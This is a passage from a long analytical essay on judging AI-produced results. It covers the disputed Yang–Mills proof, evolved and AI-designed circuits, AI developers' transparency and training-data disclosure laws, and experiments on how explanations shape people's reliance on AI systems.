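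Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must first construct the theory rigorously, which they call proving its existence, and then show that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and only a small group could read it or the Lean code. OpenAI had convened a committee of five physicists to review the material first.

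At that stage outsiders had very little with which to test the claim. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a persistent critic of the announcement, could not at first tell whether OpenAI meant that the theory existed in all of space or only in a finite volume. OpenAI said it had finished the Lean formalisation on 16 October. This was reason to expect a valid proof of something, but nobody can judge a theorem without seeing its statement. OpenAI's own mathematics advisers called on the company to release the details immediately.

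On 3 November the committee explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it was checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statement agreed with standard ones. A week later it said it was satisfied and released the Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the code is about a million lines long and quotes the committee on the written proof, which "we do not claim to fully understand". The committee had accepted the theorem largely because a computer had checked it, as mathematicians had with the four-colour theorem, and had concentrated its own effort on what the theorem meant.

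That effort was necessary. In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. Running the original code alone would have shown that the theorem followed from its definitions, but would have revealed neither problem.

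The committee took this as support for a brief review before publication. But on the same day it released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, and promised no further delays until physicists had discussed the question openly. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that a month of secrecy protected OpenAI's announcement from informed criticism. He has a good case, because the committee could have published the proof with a warning and checked it afterwards, while other experts looked for the same weaknesses. Once he had the material, he pointed out that the model's supposed "unified completion of the Standard Model" contains no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

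The release has not ended the argument over what OpenAI proved. The official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes arguments that show a series of approximations has a limit without establishing enough about that limit. Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, says that OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind of argument and so does not solve the existence part. Jaffe sits on the committee, which, according to Mint, considers that part solved. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Running Lean again would not settle the disagreement, which is over whether the theorem Lean accepted is the one the problem requires.

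Even Woit thinks that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important gives mathematicians a reason to dig through an unreadable paper. He notes that within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to explain the code, which he thinks made it pointless to keep the original explanation secret. Bastounis and colleagues warn, however, that a translation from Lean back into English needs its own check, because it can be as unfaithful as a translation from English into Lean.

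### A circuit that evolved on one chip

Devices have no equivalent of a theorem's statement, so people check them by measuring what they do. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Instead of designing the circuit, he used a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange, and started with 50 random arrangements of a block of 100 cells. The computer loaded each arrangement onto the chip, scored how well it separated the tones, then combined and randomly altered the better ones to make the next generation. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly.

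An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, a regular pulse for timing the incoming signal. Thompson supplied none, although the chip's components respond in billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second. The evolved circuit still distinguished the tones, using physical properties of the chip that designers usually try to suppress. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggested that they might be influencing the rest of the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

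The circuit's performance depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the experiment, but deteriorated outside it. It also did less well when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, though about 100 more generations restored its performance. He knew exactly how the circuit had evolved, but he could not tell from this how it worked or where it would fail.

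### Radio chips with unreadable layouts

Engineers at Princeton University have since used machine learning to design parts of radio chips. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues describe the method in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024). They divide an area of the chip into small squares, each of which can be metal or empty. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, for example, allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, which is more than 10¹²⁰. A neural network trained on simulated patterns estimates how a new pattern will carry and reflect signals, much faster than a full simulation could. A search program uses these estimates to find a pattern that meets the engineers' specification.

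The resulting layouts look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, but his group measured good performance in manufactured chips. Zheng Liu, Karahan and Sengupta reported an amplifier whose maximum output power stayed at or above half its peak value from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range. It could also carry several gigabits of data per second in several frequency bands at once.

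These layouts are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. Nobody can say why a particular square should be metal, but the equations that govern radio waves in metal are well known, so engineers can run a full simulation of the finished layout, at any frequency they choose, before manufacturing and measuring it. The simulation does not depend on the neural network's estimates, so engineers can use it to catch the network's mistakes. Sengupta acknowledges that the system still produces faulty designs that people have to correct. The origin of the layouts is also well documented, because the engineers made the simulations and trained the network on them. Knowing this does not let them read the designs, whereas people can, with effort, read the Navier–Stokes proof without knowing what the model learned from.

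### What explanations add to tests

A theorem that Lean has accepted holds in every case its statement covers, including cases nobody has thought of, whereas a measurement covers only the conditions tested. Testing more conditions helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose an engineer wants to test a circuit at ten temperatures, ten supply voltages, ten ages and ten levels of interference, and on ten copies of the chip. Varying one condition at a time takes about 50 tests, while trying every combination takes 100,000.

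A correct explanation can show her which of these tests matter. If she knows that Thompson's circuit keeps time by small delays in its components instead of a clock, she will expect it to fail when the temperature changes, since temperature affects the delays. She will also expect trouble on another chip, because no two chips have quite the same delays. Measurements on one chip at one temperature would not have revealed either problem.

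Explanations are often wrong, and a convincing one can be worse than none. In the 1980s doctors knew that patients who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing they would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The explanation was plausible and accurately described the drugs' effect on heartbeats, but it led doctors to the wrong conclusion about survival. Readers likewise accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years.

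Broader testing can also make a device dependable without anyone explaining it. Thompson later scored candidate circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution produced one that worked over a much wider range. A supporter of computational reliabilism could reasonably trust that circuit within the range tested. Such testing is often a better use of effort than seeking an explanation when tests are easy to run and the conditions of use are known in advance. It is less useful when those conditions can't be reproduced in a laboratory, or when failures are too rare or too harmful to wait for.

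Testers can use an AI system's explanation to choose their next test, even if the system may have made it up. If the system attributes a radio chip's performance to one narrow gap in the metal, an engineer can simulate the layout with the gap filled. If the performance barely changes, the explanation was wrong. The engineer does not need access to the system's training data to find this out.

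## What developers disclose and what the law requires of them

Anyone who wants to know where a model's abilities came from needs records that usually only the developer holds. Developers publish some of this information voluntarily. The European Union began requiring them to publish a little more in August 2025, and California followed.

### How much companies disclose

The broadest survey of AI companies' openness is an annual index run mainly from Stanford University. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, mostly questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Seven companies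 reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in between, averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the finished models and what effects that use has. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish their models' weights but averaged only 30, so publishing weights did not mean a company was open about how it made the model.

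No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Without this information, a buyer can't tell how well a high test score predicts the model's performance on her own problems.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several of them. They also added companies that scored very low, such as xAI. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, and Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for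 training, but it did not in 2025.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, a wider annual survey of the field, likewise reports that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Those models are also the most likely to produce a discovery whose origin somebody disputes.

A high score on the transparency index would not settle such a dispute. The indicators measure whether a company has disclosed something, and the researchers work from company reports and public documents rather than from the training data, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. The indicators also count equally, so a company can partly make up for saying nothing about its data by publishing an organisation chart and offering rewards to people who report flaws.

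Even a truthful answer may be too general. Under one indicator, developers earn a point for disclosing the five largest sources of user data in the model's training. A developer could earn that point by naming its programming agent as a source, without revealing whether it had trained the model on a particular mathematician's sessions.

### Reasons for secrecy

Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that technology companies now withhold important details of their AI proofs for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

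Companies have a respectable argument for this kind of secrecy. A developer may pay for hundreds of experiments to find out which mixture of data and training makes a model good at mathematics. If it published the answer, its rivals could use it without paying for the experiments, and companies would have less reason to run them.

Woit takes the opposite view in *A Modest Proposal*, which he wrote the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He argues that mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science, where researchers who publish a result must also describe how they got it. For an AI proof, this would mean disclosing the agents, training data, prompts and dates. One of his reasons is that other people could then use the same methods, which is what a company wants to prevent. His argument is strongest when a company seeks scientific credit. Researchers normally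 disclose their methods in return for credit, and a company that prefers to keep its methods secret can still sell access to its model without announcing discoveries.

Developers worry more specifically about copying by distillation. A rival can train on a model's written reasoning without understanding how the developer built the model, so publishing the full reasoning could give away much of what the developer paid for. This risk justifies not publishing raw reasoning, but it hardly justifies withholding it from an examiner who has promised confidentiality.

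Security is another reason for secrecy, since attackers who know which websites a developer collects text from could plant harmful text on them. Critics can reply that this risk mainly concerns future training, so it gives a developer little reason to refuse to say whether one manuscript was in a dataset completed last year. A very detailed description of old data could still help an attacker guess what the developer will collect next.

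Finally, disclosing the copyrighted works in its training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The best argument for silence is that a developer that disclosed honestly could face lawsuits that a more secretive rival escaped after doing the same thing. But that unfairness is a reason to make every company disclose, not to accept silence from all of them, since people can't enforce their rights against a company if they never learn that it used their work.

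### What mathematicians asked for and what OpenAI published

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not publish the solutions at the time. The advisory group, known as AGMAI, consists of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about creating an advisory board. AGMAI takes no payment from AI companies and has no power to make decisions for them. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from what he calls the obvious confidentiality requirements.

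More than 600 people answered AGMAI's survey on how AI companies should release mathematical results. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then gives detailed recommendations for companies that do so anyway. A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

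| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI says it will continue |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Came 15 days after OpenAI announced that it had more than 100 results |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub and is exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
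| Name the model | OpenAI calls it only an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Press reports say OpenAI did not |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | OpenAI summarised it for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | OpenAI gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
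| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | OpenAI reported posing about 4,000 problems and gave statistics on attempts |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | OpenAI promised to improve both in future releases |
| Fund work on understanding the results, and let independent bodies choose the projects | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

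OpenAI describes the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and it did well to disclose its failed attempts. The release contains 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 families for every 100 problems. This is not quite a success rate, because a family can contain several results and, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only results it judged significant. But the ratio gives a mathematician a much better idea of what to expect from the model on a new problem than the 722 manuscripts alone, which might suggest that it solves nearly everything.

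The missing prompts are harder to excuse. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes one fixed procedure for most of them, with exceptions such as the work on the Riemann zeta function, where people edited the write-up. If the prompts differed only in the problem they stated, OpenAI could have satisfied the recommendation for hundreds of manuscripts by publishing one page.

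*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an instruction from the prompts that tells the model to solve the problem even if it is "open". But *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. Without the complete prompts, readers cannot rule out that some contained a useful hint.

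The average of three hours also doesn't show how much the times varied. Solving one problem in ten minutes and another in thirty hours may reflect very different abilities, and a surprisingly quick solution to a famous problem would be a reason to check the training data for something very similar.

OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a Lean version might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts, and thezvi says none of them had a Lean version. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* reports that 42% of the proofs had no formal version and that OpenAI did not supply the machine-readable links between written and formal proofs that AGMAI had suggested. The 42% figure needs confirmation from a more direct source.

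The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the release, accuses OpenAI of ignoring the main point of AGMAI's advice and calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship (AHM, 2026). The association is right that OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request. However, AGMAI wrote its other recommendations because it expected companies to reject that request, and OpenAI followed several of those recommendations at least in part.

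A company could follow all of AGMAI's recommendations on releasing results without revealing its training data, which Woit also wants disclosed. That would leave Buckmaster's question about training unanswered.

AGMAI asks companies to search the literature for ideas related to each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This rule is sensible because earlier researchers can get credit without anyone having to establish what the model learned from. It can't help someone whose ideas were in an unpublished draft, since a literature search would not find them.

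### The European Union's summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Developers of free, open models must do this too. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the market before the duty began.

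The European Commission's template for the summary requires a company to identify large public datasets, describe the data it collected from websites and list the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. The company must also state whether it licensed material from rights holders, whether it trained on users' interactions with its models or other services, and whether it used synthetic data. If other companies' general-purpose models produced the synthetic data, it must identify those that are on the market, which could settle some disputes about distillation.

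An author can therefore learn that a company collected text from a website where she posted her work. She will not learn whether the company kept her work after filtering, because the template doesn't require a list of individual works. A user can learn that a company trained on conversations with its chatbot, but not whether hers were among them. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that companies can protect trade secrets.

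On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, including information about where training data came from and how the company selected it, and fine a company for false or misleading answers. These powers make the summaries more credible than voluntary statements, because the Commission can now check them and punish a false one. But according to the preamble, the Commission's AI Office should not assess the training data work by work for compliance with copyright, so an author who complains cannot count on the office to search the data for her work.

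A company must publish a summary of a model's training data once it puts the model on the market. OpenAI can therefore use a model internally to produce hundreds of proofs before it owes the public any summary. This leaves a large gap in disputes over discoveries, since several discoveries announced in 2026 came from unreleased models.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems made available to Californians since the beginning of 2022, whether free or paid. Developers must post on their websites a high-level summary of the datasets used to train them, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (as a range or an estimate), the period when the developer collected the data, and how it cleaned or changed the data. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material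 or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they used synthetic data.

Developers must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, a disclosure that comes unusually close to explaining an ability. For example, a developer could write that it used mathematical papers to improve the system's reasoning. This tells readers what effect the developer hoped the papers would have. To find out whether they had that effect, someone would have to retrain the model without them or estimate their influence.

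The law gives the public no right to demand more than the posted summary, and it sets no penalty of its own. Like the European law, it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that the required disclosures would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which it considers a taking of property without compensation, and would force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That decision left the law in force but did not finally settle whether it is constitutional. The complaint also shows why the wording matters so much. If a developer can comply with a few general sentences, it reveals few secrets, but readers learn almost nothing. A list detailed enough to be useful would make the objection about trade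 secrets more serious.

### Explanations of decisions about people

European law gives individuals stronger rights when a computer makes a decision about them. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy to limit its answer.

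The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that such a person has a right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency must explain them clearly enough for her to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer.

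This resembles the tests that judge a model's explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's answers. It has the same weakness, because a customer can learn which change would have reversed the decision without learning how the agency built its system or what data it used to set the weights. But because the ruling includes the word "actually", the agency has to describe the procedure it used on her data, and a plausible account of how credit checks generally work would not be enough.

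Under the court's ruling, a company cannot refuse to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same arrangement may be useful beyond credit checks, including in disputes over training data, where an independent authority could search the data for one manuscript without publishing the rest.

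Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions, including those in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those used in hiring, education or credit, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or basic rights. She can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She cannot use Article 86 to ask the developer how the system was trained.

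This right falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Since the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, people probably won't be able to use it much before then.

| Law | Who can use it | Would it explain an ability? | Would it explain one output? |
|---|---|---|---|
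| EU training summary | Anyone can read it, and the Commission can demand more | Only by naming broad sources | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone can read it | Only by naming datasets and their intended purpose | No |
| Privacy law after C-203/22 | A person subject to a qualifying automated decision | No | Yes, if the output is that decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by certain decisions based on high-risk AI | No | In part, by explaining its role in the decision |

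None of these laws gives Buckmaster or Mestre a right to know whether their drafts influenced a model. They might learn more through a lawsuit, because American courts can order a company to let the other side's experts examine its records in confidence. But the person suing needs a legal claim, and copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A mathematician whose trick reached a model through a rewritten exercise might have no copyright claim. She would have a better case if the company had promised not to train on her conversations, because she could sue over the broken promise. Even then, she would need enough evidence to persuade a court to let the case go ahead before she could see the records.

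## Studies of how explanations and secrecy change people's reliance on AI

Most people who use an AI system will never see its developer's records. They have the system's answers, any explanation that comes with them, and whatever the developer publishes. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to explanations, but far fewer on how they respond to secrecy.

### How researchers measure reliance

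The cheapest way to study trust is to ask people how much they trust a system, but what they say may not match what they do. Researchers therefore also measure agreement, which is how often a person's final answer is the same as the system's. A person who would have given that answer anyway also counts as agreeing, so some experiments ask for an estimate both before and after people see the system's. They can then calculate how far each person moved:

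weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance between her first estimate and the system's

If someone first values a flat at $1.0 million, sees the system's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether she was wise to follow the system. To find out, researchers need questions with known answers, so they can count separately how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of the system's wrong answers that people accept. The opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer, is underreliance.

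An explanation can raise agreement without improving decisions. In this invented example, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that gets 60 of them right:

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the system when it is right (60 questions) | 48 (80%) | 54 (90%) |
| Follow the system when it is wrong (40 questions) | 16 (40%) | 22 (55%) |
| Agree with the system overall | 64 | 76 |
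| Give the correct final answer | 72 | 72 |

The explanation persuades people to accept six more right answers and six more wrong ones. A study that measured only agreement would report a clear rise in reliance and miss that people made just as many mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, the general rule is:

change in accuracy = (share the system gets right × rise in following right answers) − (share it gets wrong × rise in following wrong answers)

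With the same two rises, of 10 and 15 percentage points, an explanation would improve people's accuracy by 7.5 points if the system were right 90% of the time, but reduce it by 2.5 points if the system were right only half the time. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on the system's accuracy, which experimenters often choose themselves.

### Showing people how a system works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a system's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone who had the formula's help saw the same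 flats and the same predictions. The visible formula was a complete and faithful explanation of every prediction, which is more than anyone can offer for a language model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had the eight-fact version with its workings hidden. But their own estimates were no closer to the formula's predictions, so they did not rely on it more. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

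The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to its bad prediction than people who could not. The result was the same with the lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from how unusual the flat was. In a later experiment they added a message pointing this out, and the difference between the groups almost vanished. People who could see the formula also corrected its mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before learning that it existed. This suggests that, as a precaution, users of AI systems could form their own answer before reading the system's.

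Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, questioned earlier reports that explanations improve people's decisions, because the AI system in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI system and its explanations, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could have raised people's scores by making them defer to the system more often, whether or not the explanations helped people understand.

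Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from law school entrance tests. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, people were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

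The explanations did affect people's answers. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation tended to raise people's accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people corrected the system's mistakes slightly more often when given an explanation. Most of those mistakes were easy to spot, which may have made people more cautious.

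The logic questions are especially relevant to self-reports because one of the researchers, not the AI system, wrote the explanations. There was a short argument for each possible answer, right or wrong, written without reference to how the system had chosen. An explanation can therefore influence people even if it is unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

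Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort. If checking an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither. So an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

Researchers ran five studies with 731 people to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route through the maze, and when it was wrong the route passed through a wall. On small and medium mazes the highlighted route made no clear difference. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Giving the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help, presumably because the list was tedious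 to follow.

In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People will evidently reject a wrong answer if the explanation makes the mistake obvious enough.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. The system was wrong on about a fifth of the mazes, so a check that always led to the right exit would be worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Skipping a check worth 0.2 cents is reasonable, so some of the overreliance in poorly paid experiments may come from a lack of incentive rather than misplaced trust.

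These results support explanations that a user can test, such as a calculation she can repeat or a quotation she can look up. They offer little support for explanations of where a system's abilities came from, which a user cannot check from the conversation. The researchers also designed the maze explanations to reveal every mistake, which real explanations often fail to do. A language model may support a wrong answer with an argument that hides the error.

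### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which people find easy to accept. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

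The researchers compared people's estimates with the probability the model gave to its answer, which users do not normally see. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. It was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' probabilities and about 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the explanations. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

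Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and tone of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The phrase strongly affected people's confidence, even though the researchers had told the model which one to use regardless of the model's actual confidence. A developer could therefore make users more confident in a system just by training it to write longer, more assured explanations.

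The same effect can be useful if the wording is accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates of whether its answers were right became considerably more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one.

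*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources both separately and together. Each of 308 participants received eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

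The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from those results, show how often people would be right overall if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct overall, Theta 50% right | Correct overall, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
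| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people followed it more often if it was wrong, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

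People do best with sources alone when a system is right half the time, but they do better with both sources and explanations when it is right 90% of the time, because the extra right answers they accept outweigh the extra wrong ones. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, which is doubtful. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that explanations are harmful in general, since underreliance on a very accurate system can do more harm than overreliance.

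Sources help only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 people in this experiment never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click any. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more. The links were real and mostly accurate, which users of AI systems cannot take for granted.

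People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

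Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model led people to rely on an AI system's predictions more often, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy hardly changed. The most heavily persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably, so haste alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The researchers had not planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so that result is less certain, but it agrees with Bansal and colleagues' findings.

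In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose during the experiment. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part. The researchers had told participants that the system was right about 76% of the time. If that was true for these questions, participants would have done much better by copying every answer, so they relied on the system far too little, and the explanations did not solve this problem.

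### When people take a justification for an account of origin

In most of these experiments, the explanation gave reasons why an answer was right, which were not necessarily how the system had reached it. People readily confuse the two. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine interpreted its replies as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers. Some were convinced by the step-by-step form of its mathematics, and others by its citations. One said a citation implied that the information "came from this source". Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

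Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but the main experiment happens to show why it matters. Kim and colleagues combined explanations from ChatGPT with links from another product, Perplexity, to make Theta's answers. The links helped people check the answers but had not been used to produce the explanations. A reader who treated the links as Theta's sources would have been wrong about where its text came from, even when the text was true.

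The papers an AI system cites alongside a proof may help a mathematician check it, even if the system did not learn the proof from those papers.

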